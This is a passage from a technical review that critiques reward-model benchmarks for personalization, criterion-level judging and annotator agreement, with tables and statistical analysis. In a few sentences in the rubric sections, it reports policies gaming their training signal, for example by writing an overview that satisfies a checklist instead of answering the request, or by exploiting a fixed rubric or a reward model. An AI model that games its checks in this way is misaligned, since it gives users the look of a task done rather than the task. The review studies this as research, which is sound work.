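| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3, 8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, scored by the probability of "Yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
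| *Any fixed order that ignores the prompt* | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| *A random order each time* | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

No model did better than 69.97% on pairs or 49.27% on best-of-four. Consistency is harder to interpret, because a model can be very consistent by ignoring the prompt. This may partly explain why two implicit reward models reached 56% and 59% consistency while getting only about 55% of pairs right. A model can also lose consistency by swapping two wrong answers, which does no harm in best-of-N selection. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before asking a model to rank them, so the low figures for that method may reflect the order of presentation as well as the wording.

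Zhou and Li take the drop from 70% accuracy on pairs to 49% on groups of four as a sign that reward models struggle when several candidates compete. To win in a group of four, the right answer must win three comparisons. If those were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would succeed only $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time. The real figure is higher because all three comparisons use the same score for the right answer, and when that score is high, the answer tends to win all three. With random scores, each comparison is a coin toss, but the right answer comes first a quarter of the time rather than an eighth. RM-Mistral-7B was close to these chance rates, getting 50.01% of pairs and 25.15% of groups right.

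A more realistic calculation supposes that scores scatter in a bell curve, and that the right answer's curve lies $d$ standard deviations above that of the wrong ones:

$$P(\text{pair}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{best of four}) = \int \phi(z-d)\,\Phi(z)^3\,dz$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of its area to the left of $z$. A pairwise accuracy of 70% requires $d \approx 0.74$, which gives about 47% for best-of-four. The best scalar model reached 49%, which is roughly what the pairwise result implies and so isn't evidence of a separate weakness.

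The more serious objection to RMGAP is that the prompt reveals the user's preference. Anyone who reads the request for a precise legal definition can see which answer fits, whatever their own taste. This makes the labels checkable, which is a strength, but it also makes RMGAP partly a test of instruction following. It is in effect a well-balanced test of agreement with labelled choices. Zhou and Li told the prompt-writing model to describe realistic situations and avoid naming styles, which should force a reward model to infer the preference. This did not fully work for the legal prompt, which asks for an "objective" definition when the matching answer's style is "strictly objective".

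It is still worth testing whether a reward model uses preferences stated in the prompt, because a service can put them there. In a smaller trial, Fradkin and colleagues added a description of the user's tastes to the best model's prompt, and its answers beat the ordinary ones 68% of the time by their estimates. A reward model that can't use such a description would be poorly suited to training a policy to use it.

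However, RMGAP leaves out the step of finding the relevant preference to put in the prompt. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that step matters. It combines 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 artificial users. Each full profile has about 200 statements about values and four about style. The best models chose the right answer more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements, but none got much above 75% when given the whole profile. The 99% is partly due to how the data was selected, because the team kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with just the relevant statements. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their style preferences, and the models weren't told which to prioritize, they usually chose the one with the right style.

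Without a user profile, the same models favoured secular answers over traditional ones, and five of the six favoured wordy answers over short ones. A reward model's default preferences therefore suit some users better than others.

### Personalized RewardBench: answers written for one person

You can often learn more about a user from her history than from her latest question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs questions people posted with their earlier posts. For each question, LaMP-QA also lists the points that the person wanted an answer to cover, and *Personalized RewardBench* uses these lists as personal rubrics.

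Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers of up to 100 words to each question. It was given the rubric as a list of things the user wanted when writing the chosen answer, and as a list of things to avoid when writing the rejected one. The 2,830 pairs, one per user, cover arts, lifestyle and society. Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote answers that drew complaints. The ranges below cover the average ratings in the three subject areas.

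| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the personal rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Gemini 3 Flash was again the best reward model, scoring between 72.4% and 75.9% depending on the subject. GPT-5.1 scored between 65.5% and 70.9%. Larger models weren't reliably better, and a scalar model with 7 billion parameters outscored a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in every subject.

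The models had no information about the user when they earned these scores. Ma and colleagues withheld the profiles by default because ordinary reward models have only been given a prompt and an answer, and the researchers wanted to treat all the models alike. A careful human judge who knew nothing about the user would make mistakes too, so the 24 points missing from the best score are weak evidence about whether a model can adapt to different users.

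It is just as odd that models did so much better than chance. One reason may be that the rejected answers are slightly worse in general, with helpfulness ratings around half a point lower. One example suggests how this happens. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation and explains how to approach it. The rejected answer, which had to avoid that subject, advises the student to change the focus of the research. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer the question, so most readers would prefer the chosen answer without knowing anything about the student.

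Ma and colleagues accept that personal rubrics overlap with what everybody wants, and use this example to illustrate it, but they argue that the overlap has a limit. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the true rubrics, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, and they attribute the difference of more than 20 points to personal preference. That shows the labels are consistent, but not that anyone could work out those rubrics from a user's earlier posts, as a reward model in use would have to do.

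They also checked whether writing style gave the chosen answers away. Simple classifiers that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" got 61% to 65% of cases right after training on part of the benchmark. The researchers consider this low, but it matches GPT-5.1's accuracy on the arts questions. A rewording experiment addresses the concern better. When another language model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so those models were mostly not responding to the exact wording.

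Pasting a user's profile of earlier posts into the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a "planner", a language model that reads the posts and the new question and predicts the rubric. Giving reward models the predicted rubric restored the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the level without any profile.

Training the reward models to use profiles did not reliably help either. The team tried five training methods in three subjects. Profiles improved 12 of the 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The most accurate model of all was a 3-billion-parameter one without profiles, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that scored 69% to 71%. Even that model received some context about the user, so the comparison isn't clean. In a test, a raw history is a very different input from a short list of wishes,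 and a low score with a history may only show that the model can't read it.

### Choices by real users

Language models wrote the answers in both benchmarks, and also the preferences in RMGAP. PersonalRewardBench, an earlier benchmark with a similar name, uses choices that people made for themselves. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) takes these choices from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, an international collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects.

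The benchmark includes only users with at least five recorded comparisons. A language model picked out questions on which tastes could plausibly differ, and the benchmark kept only the answer pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users. A reward model is given some of a user's past choices and has to predict the others.

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a user made each choice, keep the guesses that help predict further choices, and turn them into a short description of the person. When a 70-billion-parameter judge saw this description along with selected examples, its accuracy on the Arena users rose from 56.7% to 62.0%. On PRISM, the judge scored higher with examples of past choices (57.8%) than with demographic details such as age or country (53.9%).

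The strongest challenge to the case for adaptation comes from a reward model that had no information about individual users. Ryan and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on general Arena choices, and it scored 71.5%. Adding the personal descriptions raised the score to 72.2%, a gain well within the margin of error of about five points. Three earlier methods designed for personalization scored between 53.9% and 60.6%.

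The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bradley–Terry model learned from thousands of choices that the other methods didn't use. Half of the Arena users also had seven pairs or fewer, which is little data for learning a person's taste, and SynthesizeMe gained about 0.8 points for every extra choice it was given. Still, the result shows that a model can score well by knowing the crowd's taste, even on pairs that the builders selected for disagreement. A benchmark of this kind should always report the score of a good reward model without user information, so that readers can tell how much of a high score comes from adaptation.

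Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) also used Arena votes in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, choosing 10,794 on creative and everyday questions where technical accuracy mattered little. Two annotators looked at 50 of the answer pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. When both answers are acceptable, the vote mostly reflects which one the voter liked better.

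Seven reward models have scores on both this test and RewardBench 2. The scores range from 59.0 to 84.1 on RewardBench 2, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the subjective questions. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM was almost 13 points behind an older Skywork model on RewardBench 2, but about level with it here (62.3% against 62.1%). The three best models on RewardBench 2 were still the three best on this test. Scores on RMGAP are also closer together. The models that scored 84.1, 78.4 and 59.0 on RewardBench 2 got 68.0%, 70.0% and 62.7% of its pairs right. A developer could use RewardBench 2 to decide which models to consider, but would learn much less from it about how far apart they are in matters of taste.

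Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o write criteria that would justify choosing each answer, such as a preference for detail or brevity. Each pair of answers therefore gives two test items with opposite labels. A model that ignores the criteria must average 50% across them, for the same reason as in RMGAP. GPT-4.1 got 95.7% right when the criteria matched the voter's choice and 89.3% when they favoured the other answer, so it leaned somewhat towards the voter's choice regardless of the criteria. The team also trained a "customizable reward model" with 4 billion parameters on such items, and it scored 97.0% and 97.5%.

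Those figures are very high because the criteria came from a model that could see both answers. Real users describe what they want vaguely and before seeing any answers. When the team replaced some of the criteria with ones that favoured the other answer, GPT-4.1 fell to 72.1% on the harder items and the trained model to 93.5%. The team also used the trained model to rank twelve chatbots for different tastes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last for users who want depth and detail, and first for users who want short, readable answers.

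### Whether these tests predict better answers

A developer who wants personalized answers needs to know whether a reward model that scores well leads to them. Zhou and Li didn't test this. Ma and colleagues did, with six scalar reward models and a very small policy of half a billion parameters. In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. In the other, they used each reward model to train the policy with PPO. A larger language model then graded the resulting answers against the users' rubrics. The table gives averages over the three subjects, with grades out of 100. The policy's grade before either experiment was 13.6.

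| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade, best of 16 | Grade, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.9 | 32.9 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. The table doesn't support that. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For six models it is

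$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's place on the benchmark and its place in the experiment. It comes to 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The two parts of PersonalRewardBench do worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but with so few models even 0.37 could easily be luck. A correlation of about 0.89 would be necessary to pass the usual test of significance.

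Most of the mismatch between the benchmark and the experiments comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark, barely above chance, but second in both experiments. Without it the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, though five models would be too few to trust those either. Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, which makes it precise to within about three points. That makes each model's score more certain, but showing whether the scores predict results would require more models. Four of these six are also less than three points apart.

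Another problem with the PPO results is that the team trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Only two of the six runs improved the policy in all three subjects, and some ended far below where they started. The ranking may largely reflect which reward models a policy could exploit without that penalty.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) studies a method that takes less compute than training a policy for every user, in which the reward model influences the policy's choice of words as it writes. Accuracy on labelled pairs was also a weak guide to whether this steering favoured the answers users preferred, with Kendall rank correlations (similar to Spearman's) between 0.08 and 0.31.

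Personalized reward models can nevertheless improve a policy. *P-GenRM* (2026) used one to train two 8-billion-parameter policies on Arena users' histories, one with GRPO and one with DPO, and then graded how well new answers suited each user. Over five runs, both policies scored higher than two 70-billion-parameter models. The lower ends of the policies' confidence intervals were 3.30 and 3.33, while the upper ends of the larger models' intervals were 3.17 and 3.23. Training for individual users can therefore help, but developers don't yet have a benchmark that reliably picks which reward model to use.

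## The case for judging each criterion separately

RewardBench 2 and the personalized benchmarks differ in whose preference counts, but both score a reward model by checking which answer it ranks first. Supporters of criterion-level testing also want to see the judgments behind the ranking. An aggregation rule combines judgments on single criteria to determine which answer wins, and different judgments can produce the same winner.

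Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument for training as well as testing. Suppose a judge gives answer $y$ the scores $s_1(y), \dots, s_m(y)$ on $m$ criteria, and an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ turns them into one number, the general form that Chen and colleagues also use for Skill-RM. Then

$$y_1 \succ y_2 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathcal{A}\big(s_1(y_1),\dots,s_m(y_1)\big) > \mathcal{A}\big(s_1(y_2),\dots,s_m(y_2)\big)$$

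Anyone who has the scores and the rule can work out the preference, but many different sets of scores lead to the same one. Here are two pairs of answers to the paracetamol question, with 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it misses:

| Criterion | First pair, A | First pair, B | Second pair, A | Second pair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three bullet points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
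| Calm overdose warning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyday words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Label** | **A wins** | | **A wins** | |

If every criterion counts equally, both pairs get the same label, although A has the right dose in the first pair and the wrong dose in the second. Judging two answers on four yes-or-no criteria can produce 256 different sets of results. Each answer wins in 93 of them and the other 70 are ties, so a label in A's favour could come from any of 93 sets of results.

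The criterion judgments also remain useful when the rule changes. Suppose the developer decides that a wrong dose must always lose to a right one. A still wins the first pair, but B now wins the second. The developer can recalculate every label from the criterion judgments in seconds. With only the old labels, it would have to hire annotators again.

Large collections of labels are more informative than this suggests, since Fradkin and colleagues estimated users' tastes from votes. But they also had to measure each answer's accuracy, length and other features, so they still needed something like a separate judgment on each criterion.

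### MRMBench

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two answers about what mitochondria do. The first correctly calls them the powerhouses of the cell in a single sentence, and the second is long and gets the biology wrong. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 1.23 and the second −0.92. This ranking is correct, but the model could have reached it by detecting the error or by preferring short answers.

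Their benchmark, MRMBench, looks for evidence inside the reward model. A scalar reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. Huo and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the same list:

$$r = h\,W_r \qquad\qquad \hat{p} = \text{softmax}(h\,W_c)$$

$W_r$ contains the reward model's own weights and $W_c$ contains the probe's. The softmax function turns the probe's outputs into probabilities for labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". If the probe predicts well on new answers, $h$ must contain information about harm. The six probing tasks are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. The easy version of each task has two labels and the hard version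 has three.

GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average among the 16 models in the main results, with 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. No model did well on all six dimensions. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to capture several dimensions at once.

The easy scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A much smaller model, RM-Gemma-2B, averages 74.4%, and GPM leads it only because of harmlessness (90.9% against 54.5%); on the other five dimensions together, GPM is slightly behind. Five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes learned to give the most common label every time. RM-Gemma-2B's scores on several other dimensions also match those of unrelated models. If its probes learned only to give the most common label, then 74.4% is roughly the score for guessing that way.

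Even an excellent probe would show only that $h$ contains the information. The reward model computes its score with different weights from the probe's, $W_r$, so it could represent an answer's correctness perfectly without using it in the score.

Huo and colleagues tested whether probe accuracy matters in training. They built ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data, and trained a policy with each. On every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. Since the reward models differed only in model size and amount of preference data, more data may have improved both probe accuracy and win rate without one being a good guide to the other.

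A second experiment is more persuasive because it used the same reward model throughout. For each dimension, the researchers grouped the representations of known answers into clusters. During PPO training, they skipped any answer whose representation was far from every cluster's centre, reasoning that the reward model was scoring it on unknown grounds. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random.

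### Judging by a stated criterion

A simpler test is to give the judge a criterion and ask which answer is better by that standard alone. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to answers to questions about images. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 human judgments. Open-ended tasks have five criteria, including completeness, clarity and freedom from invented facts, and reasoning tasks have another five. Nine doctoral students compared the answers on one criterion at a time, with three students judging each item. Different criteria favoured different answers on 69% of open-ended prompts, but the builders preferred such conflicts when selecting pairs, so this figure doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

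Besides average accuracy, Xiong and colleagues use three stricter measures. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with a conflict on which the judge picks different winners for at least one pair of criteria that people had split. The conflict matching rate counts those pairs of criteria directly, and the judge must get both right. The results on open-ended tasks include two judges that developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model:

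| Judge | Single criteria | Every criterion right | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 64.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 31.4% | 66.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained as a judge | 54.4% | 9.4% | 36.1% | 17.3% |
| R1-Reward, trained from it | 55.8% | 17.7% | 45.6% | 20.4% |
| UnifiedReward, trained from it | 55.2% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 8.4% |

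Xiong and colleagues stress that even the best judge got every criterion right on only a third of prompts. Ordinary errors on single criteria are enough to explain that result. Each prompt has 3.3 criteria on average, so a judge that is right on 69.7% of single criteria would get them all right on about 30% of prompts if its errors were independent ($0.697^{3.3} \approx 0.30$).

UnifiedReward matched 8.4% of conflicts, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each criterion, because it usually chose the same answer whatever the criterion. Its pluralistic accuracy was still double the base model's. A judge that ignores the criterion can get everything right on the 31% of prompts without a conflict. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would wrongly conclude that training had taught UnifiedReward to follow criteria.

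Xiong and colleagues attribute such results to training on overall preferences, which improved judgments about what is visible in the image but not the ability to switch criteria. Results on the open-ended tasks are mixed, since R1-Reward improved on all four measures. On the reasoning tasks, however, all three judges trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched fewer conflicts than the base model did.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) let annotators write the criteria in their own words. Its benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, contains 3,725 pairs in nine tasks covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three annotators judge each pair under the written criterion and may declare a tie. The team discarded 23% of items for invalid criteria and a further 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, so the remaining criteria are probably clearer than those users would write. With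 ties included, the best existing judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.5%, and the best existing specialized reward model scored 59.7%.

The training results are more useful than the ranking. Jin and colleagues trained a scalar reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but put a criterion in front of the prompt for some of the training pairs. The full training set had 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 with a stated criterion. On text tasks, the scores were:

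- 61.4% for the base model before this training
- 54.9% after training on the ordinary pairs only
- 75.3% after training on both kinds

Training on ordinary preferences alone therefore made the model worse at applying a stated criterion to text. The larger training set partly explains the difference between the last two runs, but it can't explain the drop below the starting point. For generated images, however, the ordinary pairs alone did slightly better than the full set. The experiment also shows that a scalar model can judge by criteria, because the single number it outputs can change with the criterion in its input.

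### IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies criterion judgments to instructions with several parts. Its 842 instructions contain 5.4 constraints on average, and some depend on earlier turns of a conversation or on a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. Each instruction has eight answers that all come from one language model, as do the answers to each precise instruction in RewardBench 2. Programs or human annotators mark every answer on every constraint.

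The benchmark turns these marks into preferences without choosing any weights. Let $j_{uk}$ be 1 if answer $u$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Answer $v$ is better than answer $u$ only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk}\ \text{for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad j_{vk} > j_{uk}\ \text{for at least one } k$$

Economists call this Pareto dominance. An answer with the right dose and three bullet points dominates one with only the bullet points. If one answer has only the right dose and another has only the three bullet points, neither dominates, and the benchmark records no preference. Annotators also removed doubtful pairs, including those where the losing answer was better written. An instruction has about seven answers and eleven preferences, which cover roughly half of the possible pairs.

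The test is whether a judge's ranking respects those preferences. Wen and colleagues measure this with Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ is the number of recorded preferences that the judge orders correctly and $D$ the number it reverses, then, when there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, a fully reversed one gives −1, and random scores give 0 on average. The benchmark uses $\tau_b$, which also adjusts for ties. Wen and colleagues tested language models both with a checklist of the constraints to mark one by one and with only the instruction and the answers. Dedicated reward models could be tested only the second way.

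| Judge | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | – |
| People | – | 0.755 |

The Skywork model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, the best result of 2025. Here its average correlation was 0.133, which corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. When the constraints were in a system prompt, the correlation fell to 0.039, so its ranking was almost random.

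The contrast between 0.133 and 84.1 comes partly from their different scales, since random guessing gives a correlation of 0 but a four-way accuracy of 25%. A closer comparison is the model's 66.3% on RewardBench 2's precise instructions. By the bell-curve calculation applied to RMGAP, 66.3% on groups of four corresponds to about 83% on pairs, still far above the 57% for IF-RewardBench. The remaining difference is probably because IF-RewardBench has harder items, which cover matters such as style and social situation as well as constraints that a short program can check.

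Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513 is a fairer comparison for the Skywork model than the human figure of 0.755, because the human judges had the checklist and Gemini did not. Gemini's result shows that a judge can do much better with the same instructions and answers. But Wen and colleagues prompted Gemini for this task and let it compare every pair, whereas the Skywork model scored each answer once for general quality. The Skywork model's result may be low because it failed to detect broken constraints, or because it detected them but gave more weight to something else. A single overall score for each answer doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

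A high RewardBench 2 average therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment of complex instructions. The contrast isn't evidence that RewardBench 2 ranks reward models wrongly, though, because the Skywork model also came first among the eight dedicated reward models on IF-RewardBench.

The better argument for separate criteria is that, comparing the two columns, all nine language models tested both ways did better with the checklist, and the weaker ones gained most. However, the models were given reliable checklists that people had corrected, and they would normally have to write their own.

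### Training with checklists

If separate judgments contain more information, a policy trained on them should improve more. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) tests this on 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each instruction, small language models write answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, lists the ways they could fail. The list becomes a set of yes-or-no questions, each rated for importance from 0 to 100.

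The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then writes two answers to each instruction. The large model scores each answer 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the scores. If a program can answer the question, such as whether a word appears, they average its result with the model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average over the checklist wins. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and train the policy on them with DPO.

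For comparison, two reward models that scored well on the original RewardBench chose the winners instead. The same large model also judged the answers with nearly the same prompt and 25 scores, but without a checklist.

| Who chose the winners | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy before training* | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
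| ArmoRM, 8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Large model, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Large model, checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether answers meet specific constraints, and the last two use general questions and count wins against GPT-4. Only the checklist method improved every result, though the gain was only 0.1 points under IFEval's strict scoring, compared with 2.3 under its looser scoring.

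The last two rows are the most informative because both use the same model as judge. Without the checklist, training made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. The programs explain only part of the difference, since the checklist method still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The improvement on FollowBench was largest for constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates. The policy's score on these constraints rose from 60.0 to 66.4 with the checklist, but fell to 52.8 when the Skywork model chose the winners.

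The paper's title is too broad, however. Checklists seem to be better for training models to follow detailed instructions, but not for everything. The Skywork model did better on both general benchmarks, and by more than eight points on AlpacaEval. Three of the five benchmarks count satisfied constraints, so they resemble the checklists used in training. On the original RewardBench, the checklist scores were well below the Skywork model's on safety (71.4 against 93.0) and reasoning (88.5 against 98.1), and Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

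The quality of the checklist matters too. When the large model wrote it from the instruction alone, without seeing possible failures, the FollowBench score was 72.8 instead of 75.3, and the strict IFEval score fell to 69.5, below the starting point.

Scoring every question separately also takes a lot of computation. It took about four days on eight high-end processors, although using five scores per question instead of 25 cut the time by 55% and kept most of the benefit. Xie and colleagues reduced the computation by training a probe, like those in MRMBench, to predict whether an answer meets a criterion from the internal state of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO training with this judge raised a policy's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. An ordinary judge with 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.594 and needed 10.7 times as much judging time.

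### Whether a list of criteria misses overall quality

An experienced lawyer can often tell that one memo is better than another before she can explain why, and a rubric only covers what its author thought of. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for this concern in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers against rubrics that other legal experts had written, and also chose between pairs of answers.

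The choices recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did, with average Spearman correlations of 0.908 and 0.150, respectively. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. Language-model judges showed the same pattern.

The gap between the two methods was smaller in the lawyers' individual judgments. Single comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. Each task had only three levels to rank and about 50 judgments of each kind to average, so a moderate advantage per judgment could produce an almost perfect ranking.

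The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers using the rubric scored one answer at a time, while the others saw two side by side, and people generally find comparing two things easier than rating one. Comparing two answers on each criterion, as the Multi-Crit annotators did, would keep that advantage, but the results don't show how much of the gap would remain.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write fiction by judging its stories on each criterion separately. A frozen copy of the policy compares the stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and a story's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with half the weight always on the newest. The researchers wanted to avoid two problems with ordinary rubric training. Adding up all the criteria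 hides which one earned the reward, and a policy soon learns to exploit a list that never changes.

Human readers preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction benchmark with GPT-5.2 as judge, its win rate against the original was 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Training on separate criteria can thus improve story quality, even though it is hard to define. But Motwani and colleagues didn't compare their method with the alternative proposed in the objection, training on readers' overall choices.

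Other defenders of rubrics add a criterion for overall quality. In early trials, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, which satisfied the checklist but was useless to the reader. They added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. This is a sensible fix, but it partly supports the objection, because the new requirement is a broad judgment of the whole answer.

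*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that using separate criteria brought a language model's essay grades closer to people's mostly when the original rubric was complicated (a correlation of up to 0.464, against 0.437 for the whole rubric). With simpler rubrics, splitting them into criteria could reduce agreement.

Overall judgments are prone to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time for this reason. Yang and colleagues report results that favour overall choices, but accept that these choices are harder to break down or audit afterwards. A developer who collects both overall choices and rubric scores can use disagreements between them to find faults in the rubric. If lawyers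 keep choosing the memo with the lower score, the rubric probably lacks a criterion or gives one the wrong weight.

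## What a single preference label leaves out

An overall choice between answers, like the lawyers' choices between memos, has two possible interpretations. One answer may really be better, so annotators who pick the other are mistaken, and enough labels will cancel out their mistakes. Or people may apply different standards, so the label combines several rankings into one, and more labels of the same kind won't separate them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model can learn.

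### How often people agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT contractors agreed on which of two answers was better 73% of the time. That is modest, since two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without its screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, researchers also agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which of two summaries was better.

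Expertise doesn't raise agreement much either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Annotators for *RMB* (2024) agreed on 86% of judgments about harmlessness but only 70% of those about helpfulness. These differences by subject and criterion suggest that carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

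Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia report a much higher figure than these, a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. But the team collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This selection raises agreement however the annotators judge. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match.

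### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can score. Suppose that on every item a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular answer. Two people agree if both pick that answer or both pick the other, so their rate of agreement $a$ determines $p$:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

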